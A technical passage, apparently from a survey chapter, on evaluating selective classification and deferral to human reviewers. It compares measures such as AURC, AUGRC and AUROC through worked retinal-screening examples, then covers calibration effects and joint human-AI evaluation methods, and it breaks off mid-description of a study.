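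This example uses the earlier costs of 20 for a missed critical case, 3 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. The two samples give one photograph Grade 2 probabilities of 0.02 and 0.18, and both give another photograph 0.10. Predicting Grade 0 has an expected cost of 2 for each photograph, since the first photograph's costs under the two samples, 0.4 and 3.6, average to 2. C_2 is 0.032 for the first photograph and 0 for the second, but if the probabilities are right, the clinic gains equally from reviewing either.

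C_k can even rank two cases in the wrong order. Of the two photographs described earlier, the first had a 0 or 0.10 chance of Grade 3, and the second had a 0.44 or 0.56 chance of Grade 2. Predicting Grade 0 for the first has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1. For the second, even the best prediction, Grade 2, has an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The clinic should therefore review the second photograph first, but C_k is seven times higher for the first.

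A clinic also doesn't need C_k to distinguish a doubtful Grade 1 from a doubtful Grade 2, because expected cost already does this with a single network.

One reply is that the predictive mean may be wrong, and disagreement between networks may show where. If five networks all give Grade 2 a probability of 0.10, the training data probably determined that figure, but if their probabilities range from 0 to 0.4, the average depends partly on the networks' random starting points. An exact Bayesian average would already account for this, but averages from dropout, small ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks are not guaranteed to, and the previous section gave evidence that they are often wrong.

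A clinic can test this reply on labelled photographs by grouping those with nearly the same expected cost, splitting each group in half by critical C_k, and comparing the harm from the classifier's errors in the two halves. If errors do more harm in the half with the higher C_k, the disagreement contains information that the mean lacks. The clinic could then use C_k to correct the mean probabilities and still defer by expected cost, recalculated from the corrected probabilities. The retinal experiments don't settle whether the correction would help, because none of the ten scores uses a table of costs.

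Another reply is that the specialist may not always be right. If the specialist can remove only the reducible part of the loss, the aim is to limit regret. Franc and Paplham show that the best policy then defers when the expected regret exceeds the cost of a review, and expected regret does depend on the spread.

The photograph with Grade 2 probabilities of 0.02 and 0.18 has one sample on each side of 0.13, where the prediction with the lower expected cost changes from Grade 0 to Grade 2. If the true probability is 0.02, the best prediction is Grade 0, at an expected cost of 0.4. If it is 0.18, the best prediction is Grade 2, at an expected cost of 0.82 × 3 = 2.46. If a reviewer could find out which sample was right, the expected cost would average 1.43, compared with 2 for the classifier. The saving of 0.57 is slightly more than the review fee of 0.5. For the photograph with two samples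 of 0.10, review would save nothing, so the fee would be wasted.

Disagreement matters here, but C_k isn't the best way to measure it. If the two samples were 0.02 and 0.10, C_2 would be 0.013, but both samples would favour Grade 0, so knowing which was right wouldn't change the decision. The matched score is the expected regret under the clinic's own costs, which the clinic can compute from the same samples.

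That calculation relies on the samples being realistic. Franc and Paplham tested their rule on simulated data from a simple regression model, where they could compute the exact posterior. The rule gave the lowest regret at every training set size, but with little data it hardly differed from ranking by total uncertainty. For real classifiers, Peale and colleagues require higher-order calibration. For example, among all the photographs whose predictions are split evenly between 0.02 and 0.18, about half should have a 2% chance of Grade 2 and the other half an 18% chance. Checking this requires several independent labels per photograph, and ordinary ensembles and Bayesian networks are not guaranteed to be calibrated in this way.

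## Measuring how well a score finds the errors

To compare the scores described so far, a clinic needs photographs with known grades and a measure of how many of the classifier's errors each score fails to send to a human. Several measures are in use, and the choice of measure can change which of two scores looks better.

### The risk-coverage curve

Sort the labelled cases from least to most uncertain, so that rank 1 is the case the policy would defer last. Then accept them one at a time in that order. After k of the n cases, the coverage is k/n, and the errors accepted so far give two rates:

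- Selective risk is the number of errors divided by k, the accepted cases.
- Generalized risk is the same number divided by n, which includes the deferred cases.

Suppose the retinal clinic accepts the classifier's grades for 6,358 of the 7,948 test images, and 600 of those grades are wrong. The selective risk is 600/6,358, or 9.4%. This is the chance of a wrong grade for a patient whose photograph no specialist saw. The generalized risk is 600/7,948, or 7.5%, so the clinic should expect seven or eight of every hundred patients to get a wrong grade that no specialist reviews.

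The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every coverage. It ends at the classifier's overall error rate, because at full coverage every case is accepted, whatever the order. With a good score, the curve stays near zero for most of its length. Selective risk can rise or fall as coverage grows, but generalized risk never falls, because accepting another case cannot remove an error. Tied scores leave part of the order undefined, so Gogulapati averages the risk over all orders of the tied cases.

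The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages. The earlier results for forest types and poker hands were AURCs. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing AURC with AUGRC, the average generalized risk, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Lower is better for both.

### Ten predictions, two of them wrong

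A classifier makes ten predictions and gets two wrong. Score A ranks the errors 1st and 10th in uncertainty, so one of them is the most confident prediction. Score B ranks them 4th and 5th.

| Cases accepted | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | Generalized risk, A | Generalized risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
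| 4 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.303 | 0.194 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The averages in the last row are the AURC and the AUGRC. B is much better by AURC, and A is slightly better by AUGRC.

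A third measure is the AUROC for failures. Each correct prediction is paired with each wrong one, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct prediction has higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel's figure of 97% for handwritten digits was an AUROC. Here, two errors and eight correct predictions make 16 pairs. With score A, the error at rank 1 ranks above all eight correct predictions and the error at rank 10 ranks above none, so the AUROC is 8/16 = 0.5. With score B, only the first three correct predictions rank above the errors, so the AUROC is 6/16 = 0.375.

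The measures even lead to different conclusions about whether a score is better than chance. A random order has an expected AURC of 0.2, so B is slightly better than random and A is much worse. But a random order has an AUROC of 0.5, so by that measure A is equal to random and B is worse.

The two risk-coverage curves cross. B leaves fewer errors when the policy accepts three cases or fewer, and A leaves fewer when it accepts between five and nine. A clinic that reviews a fifth of its photographs should choose A, because A leaves one error among the eight accepted cases and B leaves two.

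### Why confident errors dominate AURC

An error at rank r adds (1/r + … + 1/n)/n to AURC, by the weights in the earlier proof about matching the score to the loss. With ten cases, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010, so nearly all of A's AURC comes from one prediction. In AUGRC, an error adds 1/n at every step from its own rank onwards. Averaged over the ten steps, this is 0.10 for an error at rank 1 and 0.01 for an error at rank 10.

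Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the AURC weight for an unlimited supply of cases. If a share G of all cases is less confident than the error, the weight is −ln(1 − G). The corresponding weight for AUGRC is proportional to G itself. Here both are scaled to average 1:

| Share of cases less confident than the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
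|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.00 |

An error can count for at most twice the average in AUGRC, but there is no such limit in AURC.

Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 where this mattered. They compared the entropy of a network with dropout left on to a score from a network trained with an extra option to abstain. The second network was more accurate and its score had a higher AUROC, but its AURC was worse. It made 446 errors, and four confident ones caused the peaks in its selective risk at coverages up to about 27%. Both networks made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A few labelling mistakes in the test set can therefore decide which score has the better AURC.

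Some users do want confident errors to count heavily. If a clinic plans to let the classifier decide only its most confident tenth of photographs, score A is useless because its top prediction is wrong. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps AURC because it gives priority to errors at low coverage. The choice made little difference in its experiments, where the rankings by AUGRC and by excess AURC (AURC minus its lowest possible value for that classifier) had a correlation of 0.91.

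If a user knows the range of coverages in advance, Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over that range only, which is more useful than either full area. For the clinic with a fixed review budget, the risk at 80% coverage matters more than any area.

### Separating accuracy from ranking

AUGRC has a simple link to accuracy and AUROC. Pick one case at random, then pick another and put the threshold at its score. AUGRC is the probability that the first case is an error and the policy accepts it. This can happen in two ways:

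1. Both cases are errors, which has probability (1 − acc)². The first is the more confident one half the time.
2. The first is an error and the second is correct, which has probability acc(1 − acc). The error is the more confident one with probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding the two gives Traub and colleagues' formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

For the ten predictions, accuracy is 0.8, so score A gets 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.10 and score B gets 0.625 × 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.12. Both results are 0.01 below the averages in the table because the formula assumes a smooth curve, while the table adds up steps. Kuboyama (2026) shows in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that the difference is always the error rate divided by 2n. This difference cannot change how scores for the same classifier compare, and it is tiny with thousands of cases.

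For a single classifier, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC always rank uncertainty scores in the same order. The two metrics can disagree when comparing different classifiers. Suppose one classifier is right 90% of the time with an AUROC of 0.80, and another is right 80% of the time with an AUROC of 0.85. The second has the better ranking, but its AUGRC is worse (0.044, compared with 0.023) because it makes twice as many errors.

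AURC also mixes the classifier's accuracy with how well the score ranks its errors, so *READY or Not* reports AUROC beside it. Excess AURC was meant to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the AURC of a perfect order, in which every error comes last. For the ten predictions, a perfect order has an AURC of 0.031, so the excess is 0.272 for A and 0.163 for B. Traub and colleagues cite several studies that found excess AURC still depends on accuracy.

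*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) uses a further rescaling in which a perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1, as Cattelan and Silva did for their ImageNet classifiers. On that scale, B gets 0.97 and A gets 1.61. The rescaling makes results easier to compare across datasets, but for a single classifier it ranks uncertainty scores in the same order as AURC, so a confident error still gets the same extra weight.

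### The case for AUGRC

Traub and colleagues judged each measure by five requirements:

- **Task alignment:** it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
- **Monotonicity:** improving either one while the other stays fixed always improves the result.
- **Ranking interpretability:** it judges an order by how many swaps would turn it into the best one, as AUROC does.
- **Score flexibility:** it works with any score, including one that does not come from the classifier's probabilities.
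- **Error flexibility:** it works when errors have different sizes, not just when answers are right or wrong.

By their analysis, AUGRC meets all five requirements. AURC fails on monotonicity and ranking interpretability, while AUROC ignores accuracy and can handle only answers marked right or wrong. Log loss and Brier loss fail because they require probabilities and also depend on whether those probabilities are accurate.

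The requirement about swaps largely determines the result. It makes an error's weight fall linearly with its rank, which rules out AURC from the start. Someone who cares mostly about low coverages, like the malware researchers, has no reason to accept the requirement.

To see whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores by each one on six image datasets. They averaged each score's rank over 500 bootstrap samples of each test set, drawn with replacement and the same size as the test set. Switching measures changed the three best scores on five of the six datasets. On BREEDS, which contains images of everyday objects and animals, one entropy score ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC.

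Their rankings changed less on the original test sets, without resampling, where the top three differed on only three of the six datasets. Many scores were also nearly tied. On CIFAR-100, the scores ranked third, fourth and fifth had AUGRCs of 0.0546, 0.0548 and 0.0550, so a change of rank among them matters little to a user.

In the benchmark's tests with dropout samples, MaxProb had a lower AUGRC than entropy on five datasets and the same AUGRC on the sixth, which has only two classes. The gap was largest on CIFAR-100 (0.0531 against 0.0566). These results add to the earlier evidence on MaxProb and entropy without relying on AURC's weights, and they agree with the matching result for a clinic that counts errors.

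### Estimating and replacing the areas

A test set gives only an estimate of the AURC on all future cases. Zhou and colleagues proved that the usual estimate is biased, because small samples give too little weight to the most confident errors. The estimate converges at a rate of √(ln n / n), slightly slower than an ordinary average. They also tested SELE, a simpler approximation by Franc and colleagues, on samples of 8 to 1,024 cases. SELE did not converge to the true AURC as the samples grew, and it was only slightly faster to compute than the usual estimate, because sorting the cases takes most of the time.

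Zhou and colleagues also used AURC as a training loss, which gives more weight to confident mistakes. Further training with this loss reduced one CIFAR-10 network's AURC to 0.0447, while further training with log loss gave 0.0497. Further training with SELE also gave 0.0447, so a poor estimate of AURC can still be a useful loss. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) notes that AURC's weights resemble those of the inverse focal loss, which also emphasises confident cases.

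Kuboyama studied how many labels it takes to compare policies. Two policies that use the same classifier and differ only in their scores are equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy takes no labels. But they rank the cases differently, and an error on almost any case could decide which has the lower AUGRC. Across 108 comparisons on nine two-class datasets, labelling only the cases on which the policies' predictions differed was always enough to identify the most accurate policy, but never the one with the lowest AUGRC. In 96 of the comparisons, 20% of the labels would not have been enough to identify the policy with the lowest AUGRC, even with the best choice of cases to label.

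In ten further comparisons of scores for pretrained image classifiers, finding with certainty which score did best on the set of cases took between 68% and 91% of its 10,000 labels. A random sample can reveal a large difference between two scores with far fewer labels, though a small difference may not be worth the labeling needed to detect it.

Neither area reflects the harm an error does unless the user builds it in. With AUGRC, the clinic can add up costs instead of counting errors. Suppose one of the two wrong predictions above misses a critical case, at a cost of 20, and the other confuses two safe grades, at a cost of 1:

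| Order of the two errors | Cost-weighted area, A | Cost-weighted area, B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed case is the more confident | 2.01 | 1.46 |
| Missed case is the less confident | 0.30 | 1.27 |

B is better in the first row, and A is better by a factor of four in the second. AUGRC without costs, AURC and AUROC each have the same value in both rows.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, built a measure of this kind for language models. Each of the 15,000 questions has its own penalty for a wrong answer, based on language models' judgments of which failures would do the most harm. A correct answer adds 1, and refusing an answerable question subtracts 2. They keep the model's highest-scoring answers, treat the rest as refusals, and average the result over every possible number of kept answers. The resulting measure, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for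 the best. As in AUGRC, an error's weight falls linearly with its rank.

In a comparison of 20 language models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 61%, but Sol's UtilityAUC was slightly lower (0.730 against 0.735). One reason is that half the questions had no valid answer, and Sol refused only 62% of those while GPT-5 refused 80%. The main comparison gave every answer the same score, so it tested each model's decision to answer or refuse, not whether a finer score could rank the answers.

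### How far a score is from a perfect order

A perfect order puts all the correct predictions before all the errors. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the accepted cases contain no errors until coverage exceeds a. At any higher coverage c, the policy has to accept some errors, and the best possible accuracy on the accepted cases is a/c. For the retinal classifier at 80% coverage, that is 0.794/0.8, or about 99.3%.

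This limit is worth checking before anyone works on a score. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small language models on diagnosing rare diseases from a list of the patient's symptoms and signs. On the rarest diseases, the best model ranked the right diagnosis first for only 4.6% of patients. At 10% coverage, even with a perfect score, the model would be right on at most 46% of the cases it kept, so no score could reach a target of 50%. The only remedies are a better model, a longer list of candidates or a lower target.

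Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between this limit and the accuracy a policy achieves the selective-classification gap. For the ten predictions at 80% coverage, the limit is 100%, score A achieves 87.5% and score B achieves 75%, so their gaps are 12.5 and 25 percentage points. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals the excess AURC. They trace it to five sources:

- **Irreducible noise.** Even the best classifier makes some errors on ambiguous inputs such as the blurred photographs.
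- **Approximation error.** The classifier may be too simple to learn the best rule for its inputs.
- **Ranking error.** The score may put cases with a high chance of error ahead of cases with a low one.
- **Statistical noise.** A small test set gives an imprecise estimate. This part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- **Practical slack.** Training may stop short of the best fit, or the cases may change after deployment.

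Their experiments varied these sources separately. On artificial data consisting of two interlocking crescents of points, the gap grew as the crescents overlapped more, and was larger for a linear classifier than for a small neural network. On photographs, the gap was widest for the images whose labels people disagreed about most. Larger networks came closer to the limit on CIFAR-100 and on a collection of car models. The gap also widened when they corrupted the test images more severely, and when they tested a tissue-slide classifier on slides from a hospital that was not in its training data.

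These experiments show that all of these conditions affect the gap, but the theory does not show how much each one contributes. Rabanser and Papernot prove that the sum of the five terms is an upper limit on the gap. They acknowledge that the terms interact, and the overlap is in fact large. Noise and approximation error among the accepted cases should together account for the whole error rate there, including any errors that a better order would have deferred, and the ranking term counts those errors again. The printed formula for approximation error also seems to contain a mistake, because it compares the classifier's chance of being right with the chance of class 1. It would count an error each time a perfect two-class classifier correctly predicted class 0.

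Another of their experiments gives a more practical test for ranking error. They trained a small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features, then checked whether those predictions were more accurate than the classifier's own MaxProb score. On CIFAR-10, the small network improved little on MaxProb. On CIFAR-100, it did much better than MaxProb from a single classifier, but not better than MaxProb from an ensemble of five. A clinic can run the same test with a few thousand labelled photographs. If the small network predicts mistakes better than the score does, the classifier's features contain information about its errors that the score leaves out.

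### Better probabilities do not always give a better order

Chow's rule needs a calibrated score, one for which, for example, about 20% of cases scored 0.2 are errors. But a calibrated score can still rank cases poorly. If a clinic gave every photograph a score of 0.206, the classifier's overall error rate, the score would be calibrated on average but useless for choosing which photographs to review.

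The usual remedy for poor calibration is to rescale the scores after training. A strictly increasing rescaling, like the earlier example of squaring every score, keeps the cases in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve and every measure based on it stay the same.

Some calibration methods make the order of cases worse. Histogram binning groups nearby scores and replaces each score with its group's average error rate. Cases in the same group then have the same score, so the policy has to choose among them at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for deferral.

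Temperature scaling is a less obvious case. It divides all the logits by one number T before turning them into probabilities. This keeps the order of the classes within an image, but it can change the order of the images. An earlier example showed this with a thousand classes, and three are enough. Rabanser and Papernot give two inputs with these logits:

| Logits | Highest probability, T = 1 | Highest probability, T = 3 |
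|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At T = 1 the policy defers the second input before the first, and at T = 3 the order reverses. The highest probability is 1/(1 + R), where R is the sum of the other classes' probabilities, each divided by the top class's probability. Raising T moves all these ratios towards 1. The first input has two alternatives with ratios of 0.37, and both rise to 0.72. The second has one alternative whose ratio is already 0.90 and can hardly rise, so its R grows less.

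With two classes, R is a single ratio and the order cannot change. On the Traub benchmark's two-class dataset of tissue slides, for example, MaxProb, entropy and the temperature-scaled score all have an AUGRC of 0.00813.

Rabanser and Papernot claim that temperature scaling swaps few cases, and their experiments support this better than their theoretical argument does. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate but left the excess AURC largely unchanged for all three networks they tried, while an ensemble of five reduced it most. Their argument is that two inputs have equal scores only at isolated temperatures, which is weak because the inputs stay swapped once T has passed the temperature where their scores cross. The adjustment by Cattelan and Silva can change the order much more, because it in effect uses a different temperature for each image.

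Jiang and colleagues report that Exomiser, a diagnostic program that ranks candidate genes, put the right answer first for 13.3% of patients with the rarest diseases. Ranking patients by their top score did not help identify the ones it got right. Ranking them by the gap between their two highest scores did, with 29.0% accuracy in the tenth of patients with the largest gaps. The gap works better because some patients' findings raise the scores of all the candidates together, and subtraction removes that shared part. Jiang and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can establish whether such a switch will help, so a clinic that wants to try one needs labelled cases.

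### What to report

A paper or an internal test should show the full curve, since the area under it doesn't show whether two policies' curves cross. Toure and Stephens point out that the policy with the best area can still be worse than another at 80% coverage, and they found an example with dropout. They calculated the area with the critical false negative rate instead of the error rate, but the same can happen with any measure of risk.

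A paper that reports an area also needs to describe fully how it was calculated. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a comparison of scores for language models, but the original report did not state the range of coverages. The reproduction computed AURC both over the whole curve and up to 73.7% coverage. For one combination of model and test, the original claim held only with the shorter range.

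*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a similar problem with cross-validation, in which researchers train several networks and test each on a different part of the data. Each network had its own temperature, so a score of 0.2 from one did not mean the same as 0.2 from another. Pooling all the cases into one ranking can therefore give a quite different AURC from averaging the AURCs of the separate networks.

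The results at the intended operating point should appear next to the area. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for retinal screening, reports the error rate at 90% coverage and the highest coverage with an error rate of 5%. The second figure describes only the test set, so it does not guarantee an error rate of 5% or less on new patients.

Each figure needs a confidence interval. *Beyond Accuracy* uses 1,000 bootstrap samples and keeps the share of each class the same in all of them. To compare two scores, it computes both on each sample and records the difference. A sample with many hard photographs makes both scores look worse, and taking the difference cancels most of that effect. If some patients have several photographs, the clinic should resample patients instead of photographs, or the intervals will be too narrow.

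Researchers have to train a network several times to measure how much a result depends on the network's random starting point, because bootstrap samples of one test set don't capture that variation. Traub and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs on most datasets, two on the largest task and ten on the tissue slides.

Finally, a score can be compared with random deferral and with a perfect order, which defers errors first. Without deferral, the retinal classifier makes about 1,640 errors on the test set. Random deferral leaves the error rate among accepted cases unchanged at every coverage, as Jürgens and colleagues note, but it still reduces the number of silent failures because the classifier decides fewer cases. Deferring a random fifth of the photographs would leave about 1,310 silent failures, and a perfect order would leave about 50. The policy in the example at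 the start left 600, so it achieved 56% of the possible improvement over random deferral. Compared with no deferral, it reduced silent failures by 63%, but random deferral would have achieved about a third of that reduction.

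## Measuring the human and the classifier together

The measures in the previous section count only the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps. People decide the deferred cases and get some wrong too.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a policy defers 200 cases that include 60 of the errors. The classifier decides the other 800 and gets 40 wrong, so the kept cases are 95% correct. The deferred cases are harder than average, so reviewers who usually get 95% of cases right may do worse on them. If they get only 80% of them right, the system gets 760 + 160 = 920 cases right. Its system accuracy, the accuracy of all the final decisions, is then 92%, rather than the 95% expected from the reviewers' usual accuracy.

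Accuracy on the kept cases can also be higher for the worse policy. Suppose a second score defers only 50 of the errors, but people find its deferred cases easier and get 90% of them right. Accuracy on the kept cases falls to 93.75%, but system accuracy rises to 93%.

### Gains over the classifier and over the human

System accuracy at a fixed review budget is the main result, but it needs to be compared with the accuracy of both the classifier alone and the reviewers alone. In the first example, the classifier alone is right on 90% of cases, so deferral adds two points. The reviewers alone would be right on 95%, so the combined system is three points less accurate than having people decide every case. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for cutting the reviewers' work by four fifths, but a report that gives only the first comparison leaves it out.

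Random deferral is the other useful comparison. If 200 cases were deferred at random, reviewers would be right on 95% of them, and system accuracy would be 91%. The uncertainty score therefore accounts for only one of the two points gained, and the other comes from reviewers being more accurate than the classifier on average.

### Measures that assume a perfect reviewer

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed early measures of this kind for moderating online comments. They simulated the moderators and assumed that they label every comment correctly. Under that assumption, for a share α of cases sent to review,

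oracle-collaborative accuracy = classifier accuracy + α × review efficiency.

Review efficiency is the share of deferred cases that the classifier would have got wrong. In the first example it is 60/200, or 30%, so the oracle-collaborative accuracy, which assumes a perfect reviewer, is 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 96%. Subtracting the deferral rate α times the reviewers' error rate on the deferred cases, here 0.2 × 0.2, gives the real accuracy of 92%. The second score gets 95% with a perfect reviewer and 93% with the real ones, so the first score is better under the oracle assumption but the second is better in practice.

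Kivlichan and colleagues preferred a second measure, oracle-collaborative AUC, because few comments are toxic, so a classifier that allows nearly all of them can still have high accuracy. They compute it by keeping the same comments under review and varying the probability threshold at which the classifier calls a comment toxic.

They trained a language model on Wikipedia discussion comments, 9.6% of them toxic, and tested it on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites, where about 2.5% were toxic. They compared five ways of producing the probabilities, including dropout and an ensemble of ten networks, and sent between 0.1% and 20% of comments to review. One policy followed common practice and ranked comments by p, the probability that a comment is toxic. The other ranked them by p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and gives the same order as MaxProb.

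The uncertainty ranking had the higher oracle-collaborative AUC throughout, by about 0.01 for the version based on the ROC curve. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the ranking helped more than any change to the model. The uncertainty ranking also raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points at some review shares, but when moderators could review many comments, ranking by toxicity found more errors per review. By the formula above, ranking by toxicity must also have had the higher oracle-collaborative accuracy in those cases, so even with a perfect reviewer, the better ranking depended on whether AUC or accuracy was used.

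The results do not show which ranking would work better with real moderators. Moderators themselves may disagree on comments with p near 0.5, and Kivlichan and colleagues left tests with real people for future work.

### The joint risk-coverage curve

*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2024) extends the risk-coverage curve to include the human's errors. The curve plots the error rate of all final decisions at each coverage, from the human's error rate at zero coverage to the classifier's at full coverage. Random deferral gives a straight line between these two points, and a good score gives a curve below that line. Where the curve is lower than both endpoints, the combined system makes fewer errors than the classifier or the human alone.

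When reviews cost nothing, the best coverage is where the combined risk of the human and the classifier is lowest. An ordinary risk-coverage curve cannot be used to find that point, because selective risk is usually lowest when the classifier decides almost no cases. Deferring more therefore looks better regardless of who receives the cases.

For diagnosis, they also plot the joint F1 score, which combines the share of positive decisions that are correct with the share of diseased patients found. It distinguishes false alarms from missed cases better than accuracy does, but it doesn't account for how serious the clinic considers each kind of error.

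The framework was tested on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with tissue analysis as the true answer. Sixty-six doctors had read the examinations, about 14 for each one. Every combined system beat both the doctors and its own classifier. On images from ultrasound machines that were absent from training, the combined systems raised F1 by about 4% over the doctors or the classifier alone and took 75% less of the doctors' time. Deferring more cases made the results worse past a certain point, which varied a lot between methods. One method did best at 60% coverage and another at 95%.

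The curves probably make the combined systems look somewhat better than they are, because Konuk and colleagues reported, for each type of model, whichever certainty measure gave the lowest joint risk at any threshold.

The choice of uncertainty method made little difference. Averaged over coverages from 50% to 100%, joint F1 on familiar hospitals ranged from about 0.78 to 0.79 across seven methods, and an ordinary network was among the best. The method with the best AURC did not have the best joint F1, but with 278 test patients, gaps this small are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

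### What deferral changed

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) evaluates deferral like a medical treatment, by how much it changed the outcome for the cases that received it. For each deferred case, the effect is +1 if the human is right and the classifier would have been wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The average effect is the human's accuracy on the deferred cases minus the classifier's.

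In the first example, the classifier would have been right on 140 of the 200 deferred cases, or 70%, and the humans were right on 80%. Deferral raised accuracy on those cases by 10 points. Multiplying by the deferral rate of 0.2 gives the two-point gain in system accuracy. A small overall gain can come from a large effect on a few cases or a small effect on many.

This calculation needs the classifier's predictions for the deferred cases. A developer can usually produce them, but an outside auditor may not have them, because the owner may refuse to release predictions that the system never used. In that case, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method economists use to evaluate policies with a cutoff. Cases just above and just below the deferral threshold are nearly alike, except that people decide those above it and the classifier decides those below. If people are right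 on 88% of cases just above the threshold and the classifier is right on 82% just below it, deferral adds about six percentage points of accuracy near the threshold, and the organisation would gain accuracy by deferring more. If the difference is negative, it should defer less.

The estimate applies only near the threshold, and it assumes that the accuracy of both the human and the classifier changes smoothly with the score. If a hospital gave every case above the threshold to its best specialist, the jump would still measure the effect of deferring to that specialist, but it would be weak evidence about the effect of deferring to anyone else.

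The evaluation methods need quite different records:

| Measure | Classifier predictions needed | Human answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle-collaborative accuracy | All cases | None |
| System accuracy at one threshold | Kept cases | Deferred cases |
| Gain over the human alone | Kept cases | All cases |
| Joint risk-coverage curve, all coverages | All cases | All cases |
| Average effect on deferred cases | Deferred cases | Deferred cases |
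| Effect at the threshold | Kept cases near it | Deferred cases near it |

All six also need the true answers, and the last needs the order of the uncertainty scores. A clinic cannot use its specialist's grade as the true one, because the specialist would then always count as correct. It also has to check a random sample of the photographs the classifier keeps, since no person looks at those in normal use.

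Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral systems on one artificial dataset and four real ones. With the most accurate system for each dataset, human answers clearly raised accuracy on the deferred cases in three of the four real datasets. When the system deferred a tenth of cases, accuracy on those cases rose by about 27 percentage points for small photographs and 30 for hate speech. For chest X-rays, the largest gain was 21 points, when the system deferred a fifth of cases.

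The exception was Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy images on which the classifier generally did better than people. Deferring more than 30% of the images lowered accuracy. At lower deferral rates, the estimated gains were 7 and 10 points, but they were not statistically significant after a very strict correction for hundreds of tests. Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral would not improve on full automation there is too strong, because the data only fail to establish a benefit.

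They also split the X-ray results by sex. Deferral raised accuracy by up to 26 points for men, while the effect for women was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the system benefits men but not women, though they would need to test the difference between the two effects to support this. The split is still useful because an average gain can hide a group that deferral doesn't help.

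The threshold method was much less informative. Most of its estimates on real data were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small and only cases near the threshold contributed much to them.

### Scoring a referral by its actual gain

Robotics researchers can run both decision-makers in the same situation, which is rarely possible in a clinic. In the robot experiments mentioned earlier, Keller and colleagues started a weaker controller and a stronger supervisor from the same 500 positions, three times each, on ten household tasks. The supervisor succeeded in about 80% of runs, while the controller succeeded in 24% at first and about half after further training.

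To score a ranking, they average the change in success from referral, which can be negative, over all referral rates and rescale it:

referral score = (gain of the ranking − gain of random referral) / (gain of a perfect ranking − gain of random referral)

Random referral scores 0, and the perfect ranking, made after seeing which referrals helped, scores 1. Each success rate comes from only three runs, so some of the measured benefit is luck, and no real uncertainty score could be expected to reach 1.

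Keller and colleagues' best uncertainty score reached 0.51, and disagreement between two separately trained controllers reached 0.48. Counting how many demonstrations of each task the controller had trained on reached 0.52, so the scores mostly reflected which tasks were unfamiliar. When they compared situations within the same task after the further training, the best score reached only 0.11. Even ranking the situations by the gain seen in one earlier run of each controller reached only 0.27, because the outcome often changed from run to run.

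A clinic should include a simple rule in its comparison, such as deferring every photograph from a new camera. If that rule does as well as the uncertainty score, the clinic has not shown that the score can pick out individual patients to defer.

### How people decide cases they know were deferred

Most evaluations use old records of human answers, given by people who knew nothing of any classifier. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people answer the same way when they work with one. The task was to say whether a photo from an automatic camera in the Serengeti showed an animal. In the historical records, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and the classifier on 97.2%. A policy that deferred 1% of images to humans looked better than either alone.

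The researchers then showed 198 people recruited online 80 deferred images, chosen so that the classifier was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a note that the classifier had deferred, 20 with the classifier's prediction, and 20 with both.

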